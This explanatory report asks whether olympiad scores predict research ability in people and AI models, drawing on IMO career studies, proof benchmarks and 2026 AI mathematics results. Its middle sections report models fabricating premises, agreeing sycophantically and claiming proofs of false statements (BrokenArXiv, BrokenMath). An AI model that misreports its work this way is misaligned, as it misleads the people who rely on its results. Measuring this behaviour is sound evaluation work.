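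Skill at writing proofs is partly separate from skill at constructing objects. Kimi K2.6 scored 43.5% on the problems that required only a proof, against GPT-5.5's 62.4%, but the objects it constructed passed as often as GPT-5.5's. Counting the best of four attempts, Kimi scored 83.7% on the construction problems and GPT-5.5 scored 77.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the proofs that did not get full marks by their main error. In 41.2% of cases the solution lacked the central idea, and in 20.0% it proved or optimised the wrong thing. False intermediate results, faulty induction, unjustified leaps and missing cases together made up 25.5%, and most of the rest were formatting problems or answers that could not be scored. These shares cover all ten models, including several weak ones, so we can infer little about GPT-5.5 from them. Still, models now appear to lose more marks by missing the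 key idea than by making isolated slips in a good argument. Human contestants usually fail for the same reason, though they are more likely to leave the page blank.

Several things probably explain the difference between 65.4% here and 98.2% on the USAMO. The USAMO mixes combinatorics with subjects that suit models better. The *ComBench* marking scale is also coarse, since a half-finished proof gets 1 point out of 7. The study does not report how often models got the final answer right with a bad proof, so it cannot directly measure the gap between answers and arguments.

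*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a benchmark that requires almost no mathematical knowledge. In its 15 tasks, models write, check or complete proofs about abstract symbols. A typical step is to conclude B from "A or B" and "not A". The models write in a formal language simple enough for its rules to fit in a short prompt, and a program finds the first real error, ignoring small deviations in notation.

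Models that score similarly on final answers can score very differently on ProofGrid. On MATH-500, which grades final answers, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of ProofGrid's easier proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 94% and 49%, respectively. The leading models of 2026 do well on several of ProofGrid's basic tasks, but none can solve the hardest ones.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that the best models often had a good overall plan for a proof but made mistakes carrying it out. Models also wrote steps that they rejected as invalid when shown the same steps in isolation, so they had the relevant rule available but failed to apply it in the middle of a long argument. In *ComBench*, by contrast, models usually lacked the plan, probably because olympiad problems demand more ingenuity, while in formal logic even a small slip can invalidate a proof. Unfamiliar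 notation may account for some of the errors in the formal proofs, although the lenient checker reduces that problem.

Models also still invent facts. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a proof about the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory. The model falsely stated that this measure is equivalent to a much simpler one, called the claim "a fundamental result", and reasoned correctly from there. In another case, the model applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold. Errors like these are harder to catch than a bad calculation, because everything after the false premise can be valid.

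### Proofs of false statements

The MathArena team built BrokenArXiv to test what a model does when told to prove a false statement, which contest problems can't show. A language model takes a result from the summary of a recent mathematics paper and alters it to contradict the original, for example by reversing an implication. In a simple case, "every multiple of 4 is even" would become "every even number is a multiple of 4". A team member reviews the altered statement, and the models being tested are then told to prove it.

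A model passes if it says the statement is false or that it cannot find a proof, and fails if it claims to have proved it. An LLM judge grades the responses, which is much easier than marking a proof because the judge only has to see whether the model is attempting one. The team checked the judge's decisions by hand and found almost all of them correct. If the original paper is right, every claimed proof must contain an error, so each failure is a definite case of unsound reasoning.

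The results from May 2026 cover 87 statements:

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | 9.2% |
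| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect proofs on the USAMO but claimed to prove more than 60% of the false statements. GPT-5.5, released a month later, did 34 points better on those statements. With 87 statements, the 95% margin on GPT-5.5's score is about nine or ten points either way, so the improvement is far too large to be chance. Stronger models have come out since and could score higher still.

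Models also sometimes accept false statements in contest problems. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, altered 2025 competition problems so that their statements were false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Special prompts and extra training made this less common but did not eliminate it.

One explanation is that this is an exam habit. In a contest, and in nearly all the textbook exercises that models train on, a statement that follows the words "prove that" is true, so doubting it wastes time. A model that has learned this from many examples would treat the instruction as evidence that the statement is true, look for an argument that reaches it, and treat gaps in that argument as details to fill in. On this view, success on olympiads and failure on BrokenArXiv have a common cause.

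It could also be a separate failing. Language models tend to agree with users on many subjects, which is known as sycophancy, and an instruction to prove something implies that the user believes it. Models may also be unable to tell a good proof from a bad one near the limit of their ability. That would explain why the models of 2025 nearly always claimed success on USAMO problems, where the statements to be proved were true.

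Refuting a research-level claim can be very hard, but a model can pass this test by admitting that it has no proof, so the difficulty of the mathematics doesn't fully explain the failures. Obedience to the instruction to prove the statement doesn't fully explain them either. When the MathArena team allowed models to disprove a statement as well as prove it, the models still judged true statements more accurately than false ones. Some bias towards "true" therefore remains without the instruction to prove, which fits the exam-habit view, though false statements may also just be harder to judge.

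Both causes probably contribute. An experiment could help separate them by giving models true statements that are far too hard for them to prove. If a model produces supposed proofs of these as often as it does of false statements, its main problem is failing to detect flaws in its own arguments. If it does so much less often, something specific to false statements must be misleading it. In either case, a contest score cannot reveal the weakness, because a model loses no marks for treating every statement it has to prove as true.

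### One part at a time

The way an exam presents its questions can also change the same model's score. In all 16 comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, models scored higher when they received a science problem one part at a time instead of all at once. The gain averaged about nine percentage points, ranging from under one point for GPT-5.5 on the international chemistry exam to almost 19 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Chinese physics exam.

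Gains of this size can change a model's medal. On the 2025 IPhO, GPT-5.5 rose from 20.80 to 25.63 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 22.84 to 25.67, both passing the gold threshold of 23.4. On the 2025 IChO, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 31.15 to 41.68, passing the gold threshold of 36.6.

The figures for GPT-5.5 come from the experiment that compared the two formats. The main results table in the same paper gives it 22.08 on that physics exam, below the gold line, also when given one part at a time. The two part-by-part scores differ by 3.55 points, not much less than the 4.83 points gained by changing the format. The consistent direction of all 16 results is therefore safer evidence than any single medal.

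Dividing a problem probably helps because the model can work on one question at a time, with fresh space to work in, and is less likely to skip a part. It does not reveal extra clues, since a model that receives the whole problem can already see every part. The procedure also let a model retry a part up to five times if its answer was empty or unfinished, and separate answers may be easier for the judge to match to the marking scheme. If any of these explanations is right, the model lost some marks in the all-at-once format because it had trouble managing a long task, even though it could do the physics or chemistry involved.

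In both formats, the biggest clue remains: the examiner has already decided which quantities matter and in what order to find them. A student who must calculate a force in part A and an energy in part B has most of the plan for part C, whereas scientists have to make that plan themselves. Giving models only the last question of each problem, with the same data, would show how much of a physics score depends on the examiner's plan.

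## Do olympiad results predict scientific achievement in people?

Olympiad results do predict later achievement in mathematics, and the link lasts for decades. Teenagers who score higher at the IMO later publish more mathematics, and gold medallists win major prizes far more often than graduates of the best universities. Chemistry and biology medallists have so far won almost no major prizes. The mathematics results are good evidence that the contest requires some ability that research also requires. They are much weaker evidence about AI systems, because a model can reach the same score in a very different way.

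### What became of 4,710 contestants

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed the 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. For those who took part more than once, the study used the last attempt. Agarwal and Gaule looked up each name in a database of mathematics doctorates and in MathSciNet, an index of mathematical publications, and counted papers and citations up to 2015. They also recorded who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is an honour, and who had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

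About 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1% spoke at the congress and 0.2% won a Fields Medal. After adjusting for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point, out of 42, went with:

- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate
- 2.6% more publications
- 4.3% more citations (4.5% in the 2018 working-paper version of *Invisible Geniuses*)
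- a 0.1 point higher chance of speaking at the congress
- a 0.03 point higher chance of a Fields Medal

If the pattern holds across the whole scale, a contestant with 35 points would publish about 70% more than one with 15 and receive more than twice as many citations. Points on the two hardest problems of each exam predicted later achievement more strongly than points on the other four. Each point on the hardest problems predicted a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for the other problems, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

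Part of the link comes from career choice, since high scorers are more likely to become mathematicians. But the 2018 version also analysed the 1,023 contestants with a mathematics doctorate separately, and each additional point was still associated with about 2% more publications and 4% more citations. The link was somewhat weaker but still present among people who had sat the same olympiad and attended the same graduate school.

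The IMO score alone explains only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations, or a correlation of about 0.28. This probably understates how much mathematical talent matters in the wider population, because everyone in the sample had already qualified for a national team. A correlation shrinks when a study leaves out most of the range of talent. Height predicts little about success among professional basketball players for the same reason.

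Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists with the 89,068 people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1990 and 2010. IMO gold medallists with a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as doctoral graduates of the ten best departments. Only a handful of the 4,710 contestants won the medal, so the fifty-fold figure is imprecise. The Fields Medal also goes only to mathematicians aged 40 or under, which favours people who start early.

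### Did the medals themselves help?

A medal could advance a career even if the score behind it measured nothing, because it looks good on a university application and may persuade a teenager to stay in mathematics. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants just above and just below the medal thresholds. In 2000, for example, a gold medal required 30 points. A student with 29 points is almost as good as one with 30, but doesn't get a gold medal. If medals themselves help, later success should jump at the threshold instead of rising steadily with the score. Contestants cannot aim for the threshold, because nobody knows it until after the exam.

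The study pooled the gold, silver and bronze thresholds and found no clear jump. Winning the better medal raised the chance of a doctorate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% range from −3.5 to +6.3. For publications, the range was from about 12% fewer to 16% more. These results rule out a large effect but not a modest one, since the top of the doctorate range, about 6 percentage points, is as much as six extra marks would predict. The estimates for individual medals are even less reliable. Contestants who just reached bronze were 11 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate, which is hard to explain except as chance, and the estimate for gold is too imprecise to be useful.

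Scores also predicted later success among people with the same medal. Gold medallists with more points did better than other gold medallists on all four outcomes that the 2018 version examined, and the same was true of bronze medallists. Outsiders rarely see the exact score, so this is further evidence that the link comes from the contestants themselves. The comparison cannot show whether reaching the IMO or spending years preparing for it made them better mathematicians, because everyone in the sample had done both.

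### Equal scores, unequal careers

Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were about 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from high-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule report that the low-income group also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Those two percentages are differences in logarithms, which approximate percentage differences well only when they are small. An exact conversion gives about 29% and 43%.

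Worse universities and less money could explain the gap. Agarwal and Gaule also consider a second explanation, but find evidence against it. Students in poorer countries might train harder for the contest, perhaps because a medal is their way into a good university, and would then have less ability or less interest in mathematics than others with the same score. But contestants from poorer countries were less likely to have competed at several IMOs, which suggests they trained less. They were also less likely to take a doctorate at home and no more likely to take one abroad, and weak mathematics departments in their home countries accounted for part of the difference.

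*Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists* (2024) partly contradicts that study. It found that medallists from poorer countries were just as likely as those from richer countries to become academic mathematicians, but had weaker academic records. In both studies, people with similar contest results went on to do unequal amounts of research.

### Prizes, and the other sciences

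Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, asked the same question about the science olympiads. Only about 1,000 students a year win a medal, but former medallists receive about a tenth of the most prestigious prizes in science. They are 20 times as likely to win one as graduates of top universities. About 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists win a major prize, 60 times the rate for alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

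These figures have changed between versions. In a November 2024 draft, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) put the medallists' share of prizes at 5% and the rate for IMO gold medallists at one in 56. For that draft, they listed 126 awards in science, mathematics and engineering, identified their winners from 2010 to 2023, and matched the winners' names to the records of 37,244 olympiad contestants. Separately, they traced the education of the top 100 scorers in each of the five olympiads held in 2000.

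| Olympiad | Top scorers of 2000 with a doctorate | Major prizes won by former contestants, 2010–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65% | About 88 |
| Informatics | 46% | 10 |
| Physics | 66% | 9 |
| Chemistry | 66% | 1 |
| Biology | 48% | 0 |

The chemistry contestants became researchers as often as the mathematicians did but won almost no prizes. The ages of the contests may explain some of the differences between subjects, since the biology olympiad began only in 1990 and many prizes come late in a career. Age is unlikely to explain all of them, because the chemistry olympiad began in 1968, while former contestants in the informatics olympiad, which began in 1989, have already won ten prizes. The mathematics contests may attract more of the strongest students because they need only pen and paper. Mathematical problem-solving may also be more widely useful, since former IMO contestants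 won 11 of their prizes outside mathematics. The human evidence supports giving a lot of weight to mathematics scores and much less to chemistry and biology scores.

The comparison with universities somewhat overstates the medallists' advantage. The draft divided prizes by all undergraduates at ten leading universities, including those who studied law or literature. It also counted students who enrolled as late as 2009 but olympiad contestants only up to 2003, so the youngest graduates had less time to win prizes. Correcting for both would narrow the gap, but for IMO gold medallists it is probably too large to disappear.

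Other tests taken in youth also predict later achievement. A Finnish study cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that men in the top tenth on an army intelligence test were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to become inventors (the average rate was 1%). In the United States, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth recruited adolescents who scored in the top 1% on university entrance exams, and *Nature* (2016) reports that many became leading scientists and innovators. The American study is weaker evidence, because many participants also attended enrichment programmes that may have helped them.

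### Strong prediction, rare success

An olympiad score is a strong predictor of winning a major prize. If 3 in 100 gold medallists win one, their rate is 60 times that of MIT graduates, of whom about 1 in 2,000 do. A committee that wanted to fund future prizewinners would do much better to choose 100 gold medallists than 100 MIT graduates, but it should still expect about 97 of the medallists not to win.

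There are so few prizes that most medallists would not win one even if all of them were capable of prizewinning work. Many also leave research. According to *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, more than three quarters of medallists' non-academic jobs are in software, economics or finance. Even at the higher estimate, 90% of the prizes go to people who never won an olympiad medal.

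### Why the link may not hold for models

Contest scores predict research achievement partly because they reflect traits the exam does not test directly. A student who does well at the IMO has usually learned quickly, enjoyed the subject and kept working at hard problems for years, all of which helps in a research career. In a randomised trial reported in *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026), 620 of the strongest young mathematicians from 44 countries received either an 18-week online course in combinatorics or similar material to study alone. About half of those offered the course hardly took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged to the end. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that the IMO may select for persistence as much as for ability.

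A model's persistence and interest depend mostly on its design. It works on whatever problem it receives for as long as its developers allow, and it does not choose a career. A teenager's IMO score is also a forecast of what they will be able to do after years of further study, since few gold medallists can do original research at 17. A released model does not go through those years of study, so its score is useful only as a sign of what it can already do.

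The larger difference is in training. Developers can train a model directly on more contest problems than any student could attempt. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a score is the sum of general ability, g, and a gain from contest practice, p, which vary independently. Suppose also that research ability is g + kp, where k is the share of the practice gain that carries over to research. The best straight-line forecast then gives, for each extra point of score,

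gain in research ability = (V₁ + kV₂)/(V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ is the variance of g and V₂ the variance of p. If contestants differ mostly in ability, with V₁ = 4 and V₂ = 1, each point of score predicts 0.8 points of research ability even when nothing carries over (k = 0). If models differ mostly in how much contest training they received, with V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 4, each point predicts only 0.2. The exam is the same in both cases, but the score is a much worse guide.

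In the 2026 trial, 39 of the 620 students later competed at the IMO. Among those 39, students who had been offered the course scored 2.83 points higher on combinatorics than the others, or about 50% higher, but no better in algebra, geometry or number theory. This shows that training can raise a contest score without a visible improvement in closely related subjects, although 39 people and one short course provide only weak evidence about practice in general.

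However, k may be high. In the example with V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 4, a carry-over of three quarters restores the forecast to 0.8. Solving hard problems requires trying several approaches, noticing when one has failed and checking a long argument, and a researcher needs the same habits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that solving advanced problems as a teenager might directly improve later research. IMO contestants are also among the most heavily coached exam-takers in the world, yet their scores still predict research decades later. If coaching produced only exam technique, that link should be weaker than it is.

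That is a good reason not to dismiss a model's score just because it trained for the test. But the students who practise most are usually those who like mathematics and learn it fast, so the human studies cannot separate the skill that practice builds from the qualities that led someone to practise. In the *OMEGA* experiments, training small models on one kind of problem carried over poorly to problems that needed a new strategy, which suggests a low k. The leading models train on a far wider range of material, and their k could be much higher. We cannot tell from their contest scores, because a model with a high k and one with a low k can both get full marks.

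## Do olympiad results predict research ability in AI systems?

In mathematics, models that do better in contests also do better on problems from recent research papers, and sixteen months after the first AI gold medals, an AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Contest scores were therefore an early sign of research ability. They could not be used to predict how far that ability would go, because the best models were already close to full marks in spring 2026, before the most important results. There is much less evidence either way in physics, chemistry and biology.

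### The argument over the gold medals

A month after the 2025 IMO, Johns Hopkins mathematician Emily Riehl made the sceptics' case in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She wrote that the olympiad lasts nine hours, while a research problem can take nine years. She quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who said that when he arrived at Cambridge as a student with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". She also cited a narrower point from Terence Tao, another gold medallist, that what AI can do depends on how the testers set up the test.

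Riehl had tried the chatbots of the time on her own field. Their arguments tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier, and every model she asked made the same false assumption about a type of infinite-dimensional category. She would trust an AI proof that she couldn't check herself only if a proof assistant such as Lean had verified it, and she thought AI could not quite produce such verified proofs yet.

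In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (2026), Beckett Bradford, a high-school student in New York, calls the ability to solve contest problems "notable". He disagrees with people he has heard dismiss the problems because their writers design them for techniques a teenager would know. He once invented a problem and solved it in about forty minutes. He then gave it to GPT-6, which found a much cleaner solution by a different approach in about three. The problem was his own, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answer.

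But Bradford doesn't claim that such a model can do research. In his experience, skill at solving olympiad problems translates poorly into writing good ones, and he calls solving "a narrow piece of olympiad math". He and Riehl could both be right if solving problems posed by others is a real ability and research also requires other abilities.

### FrontierScience

In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) built one set of olympiad-style questions and another of research tasks in physics, chemistry and biology, and tested models on both.

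For the Olympiad set, 42 former medallists and national-team coaches wrote new questions at least as hard as those of an international olympiad. Each answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. One physics question describes two bodies orbiting each other and asks where a third, much lighter object could keep pace with them on the far side of the heavier body. The answer is R(1 + 5α/12) from the centre of mass, where R is the distance between the two bodies and α is the lighter one's small share of their total mass.

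For the Research set, 45 doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote tasks that could come up in a research project, each meant to take at least three to five hours. One chemistry task concerns phthalocyanines, a family of dyes with ring-shaped molecules. The solver must explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in the ring affects the molecule's electrons, spectra and reactions, and which synthesis method makes the change possible. An answer can earn up to ten points on a rubric and needs at least seven to pass.

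Other experts reviewed every question. The team published 100 Olympiad and 60 Research questions and kept the rest private to check later for contamination. GPT-5 graded all the answers, and the scores are averages over 20 runs for the Olympiad set and 30 for the Research set.

GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set, one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and 25% on the Research set, the same as the older GPT-5. The study only tested models from 2025 or earlier, so today's models would probably score higher on both.

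### What the gap could mean

The 52-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, since the 95% margins of error are at most about 8 points for the 100 questions and 11 points for the 60. But the gap does not necessarily mean that models are good at exams and lack a separate ability needed for research.

Part of the 52-point gap may come from the pass mark of seven points out of ten. Suppose a model's answers average 5.65 points, with a standard deviation of 2. If the marks follow a bell curve, a quarter of the answers will pass. With partial credit, the same answers would score 56.5%, and the gap would shrink to about 20 points. The Olympiad set is also strict, though, since one slip in the algebra loses all the credit for a question.

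The rubrics also give points for specialist knowledge. In the phthalocyanine task, one point is for describing a reaction in which sulfur compounds called thiolates help four smaller units join into a ring. Solvers are asked only for the "synthetic methodology", and one who didn't already know the reaction would struggle to deduce it. A chemist would look it up, but the models had no web access.

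The team discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's models had answered well, so both scores depend partly on which models it used for filtering. Wang and colleagues expect that this made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for others.

No people took the test either, so it is unclear whether 25% is a poor result or an excellent one. Each Research question comes from one scientist's specialty, and a good physicist from another branch of physics might also pass fewer than a quarter of them.

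Some evidence suggests that the two sets draw on a common ability. When GPT-5.2 spent longer reasoning, its score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad set and from 18% to 25% on the Research set. The errors the team found in the models' answers were also ordinary, such as faulty logic, miscalculations, false facts and misunderstood niche concepts.

GPT-5.2 had the best Olympiad score of any model yet tied with GPT-5 on the Research set, which is some evidence that Olympiad scores don't predict research ability. But the Research set has 60 questions, so a difference of several points could easily go undetected, and GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have raised its own score.

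FrontierScience therefore shows that a high score on short problems does not guarantee one on long, open-ended tasks, but it is weak evidence that models lack a distinct research ability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even the Research set leaves out a large part of research, because it supplies the question.

### Contest ranks and research ranks

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison, because the MathArena team tested the same models on the 2026 USAMO and on ArXivMath, a set of 103 questions from research papers posted between January and April 2026. A language model reads the summary of a new paper and turns its main result into a question with a definite answer. For example, if a paper proved that some kind of network with n points has at most 3n − 6 links, the question would ask for the maximum number of links. The language model then checks that the question makes sense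 on its own, that earlier work doesn't already give the answer, and that the paper comes from researchers with the relevant expertise. A member of the team reviews the remaining questions. The tested models get no web search, because they could use it to find the paper.

*Beyond Benchmarks* gives both scores for seven models:

| Model | USAMO 2026 | Rank | ArXivMath | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
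| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 1 | 74.1% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 2 | 67.0% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 3 | 66.4% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 4 | 59.8% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 5 | 56.2% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 6 | 58.0% | 5 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 7 | 45.0% | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models, and d for the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

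ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Only Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 change places. Each one's rank differs by 1, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/336, or about 0.96. Seven models can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and only seven of those match the contest ranking at least this closely. If the two tests were unrelated, a match this close would occur about 0.14% of the time.

The link is therefore real, but seven models are too few to show how strong it is. The approximate 95% range for the correlation is 0.77 to 0.99. The team also picked models that vary widely in strength, which makes them easy to rank. The correlation among only the best few could be much lower.

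The ranks also don't show how large the differences are. GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 21 points on the USAMO, which tests contest proofs, but by only 0.6 points on the research questions in ArXivMath, less than the value of a single question.

ArXivMath also has some of the weaknesses of a contest. It grades only final answers, so a model can guess a formula from small cases, and every question is guaranteed to have an answer.

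Two tests can be highly correlated and still measure very different things. MathArena's BrokenArXiv tests whether a model will claim to prove a false statement. It ranks the same seven models in the same order as the USAMO, except that the bottom two swap places, so the correlation is again 0.96. Yet GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on the USAMO, claimed to prove more than 60% of the false statements.

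### Is it all one factor?

Contest scores could track research scores across AI models even if olympiad skill doesn't help with research. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more years of lessons. Similarly, a model with more parameters, data and training tends to be better at nearly everything, so any two hard tests will rank a mixed group of models in much the same order.

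Suppose each score is the sum of a general factor that both tests share, with variance V, and a skill that only one of the tests needs, with variance W. If the two specific skills are unrelated, the correlation between the scores is

V/(V + W)

With V = 9 and W = 1, the correlation is 0.9, even though contest skill and research skill are related only through the general factor. Among models with the same general strength, V is zero, so the correlation is also zero.

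Psychologists use latent factor models to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied one to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and found a single dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. An analysis that treats this factor as "reasoning ability" would largely be measuring how many parameters each model has.

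Kearns then built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. It fitted the data better than the standard factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also forecast scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than methods based only on scaling laws, which predict performance from an AI model's size and training. AI models therefore seem to have distinguishable abilities, but a simple correlation between two benchmarks can't reveal them.

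Applying this to the seven MathArena models takes some caution. The Oxford thesis used older benchmarks, and leading companies often keep their models' sizes secret. Training in long chains of reasoning may now matter as much as size, and it could directly improve both contest and research work.

Olympiad scores can predict research ability even if both simply reflect a model's general strength, as long as the correlation holds. Someone choosing a model for mathematical research in spring 2026 would have done well to pick the one with the highest USAMO score. The prediction would fail for a model that owed its score mainly to contest training. The fairly small model that earned full marks on 10 of 12 olympiad problems would be a good test case, because its contest results are far better than its size would suggest. If it also did unusually well on research questions, general strength would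 not fully explain the link between olympiad and research results.

### From contests to open problems

Since the summer of 2026, AI systems' mathematical results have provided more direct evidence of research ability than any benchmark can. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reported that by July AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Its example was the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model named Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told the magazine that such models are "changing dramatically" how mathematicians do research.

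OpenAI began training another internal model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful service for subscribers.

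TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore produced a result on about 9% of them and failed on the rest. Comparing this rate with an exam mark makes little sense, because nobody had solved these problems before.

Some of the successes are also partial. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science, combinatorics and related fields, includes one on how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians already knew that seven are enough. The new result is that five are too few, which leaves open whether the answer is six or seven.

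These problems lack the clues that help contestants. An open conjecture may be false, for example, and several of the results are refutations, which exam technique can't account for. One is a counterexample to a conjecture about periodic tilings in three dimensions. Another shows that Borsuk's conjecture fails in nine dimensions. The conjecture, already known to fail in higher dimensions, says that any shape in n dimensions can be cut into n + 1 parts of smaller diameter.

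Checking is harder without an answer key. OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs, which a program can verify. Human readers have to check the rest, and the company warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Within a day, it withdrew three of the 722 papers because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. That is a small share, but one day is very little time to read hundreds of research papers, so more errors may well turn up among the proofs without a Lean version. A model's habit of claiming proofs it doesn't have carries no penalty in a contest, but it is a serious problem in research.

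### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result is a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero only at certain easily described points and along one particular line. For more than 160 years, nobody could prove it. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof "working with Claude".

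Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. That is likely more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

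A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate programs confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, not an easier theorem with the same name. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof.

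This meets the condition Riehl set in 2025 for trusting an AI proof. It is also a striking change from the spring, when the MathArena team asked models for Lean proofs of 41 results from new research papers. The best models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, each proved seven.

The Riemann proof shows what an expert and a model can do together, but it is less clear as evidence of what a model can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas OpenAI's October results mostly came from one prompt each. The October results are therefore the better comparison with a contest, where the model also works without help.

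On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. In early 2025, by contrast, models shown a correct and an incorrect olympiad solution could hardly tell which was correct.

### What is left of the sceptics' case

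Riehl and Buzzard were right about the models of 2025, which could win a gold medal but were of little help with research at the frontier. But the sceptical view was a poor forecast, because AI systems went from gold-medal scores to significant results of their own in about a year, while Buzzard needed years of study to get from his medal to original research.

This order of events does not prove that contest skill led to research skill. Between 2025 and 2026, developers also gave models more computing power and better tools, and the models' scores rose on nearly every kind of test, so almost any of those tests would look like a good predictor in hindsight. Also, most of the systems with published contest scores did not produce the biggest discoveries. OpenAI's internal model began training after the July 2026 IMO, so even a perfect score on that exam would not show how well it solves unseen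 contest problems.

Contest scores are also capped. A model that could resolve the Navier–Stokes problem could beat GPT-5.5's USAMO score by at most 1.8 percentage points, less than one of the exam's 42 marks. Contests were useful as a warning while scores were rising, but they can no longer distinguish a model that solves a typical research question from one that solves a famous open problem.

The sceptics' remaining argument is that research also involves choosing problems and making conjectures. People posed the Riemann hypothesis and Erdős's problems, and OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems for its model. Neither contests nor ArXivMath tests the choice of problem. The MathArena team lists making conjectures among the abilities that its tests leave out, and Bradford's experience with olympiad problems suggests that models are weaker at it. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), has described a future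 of "big mathematics" in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work.

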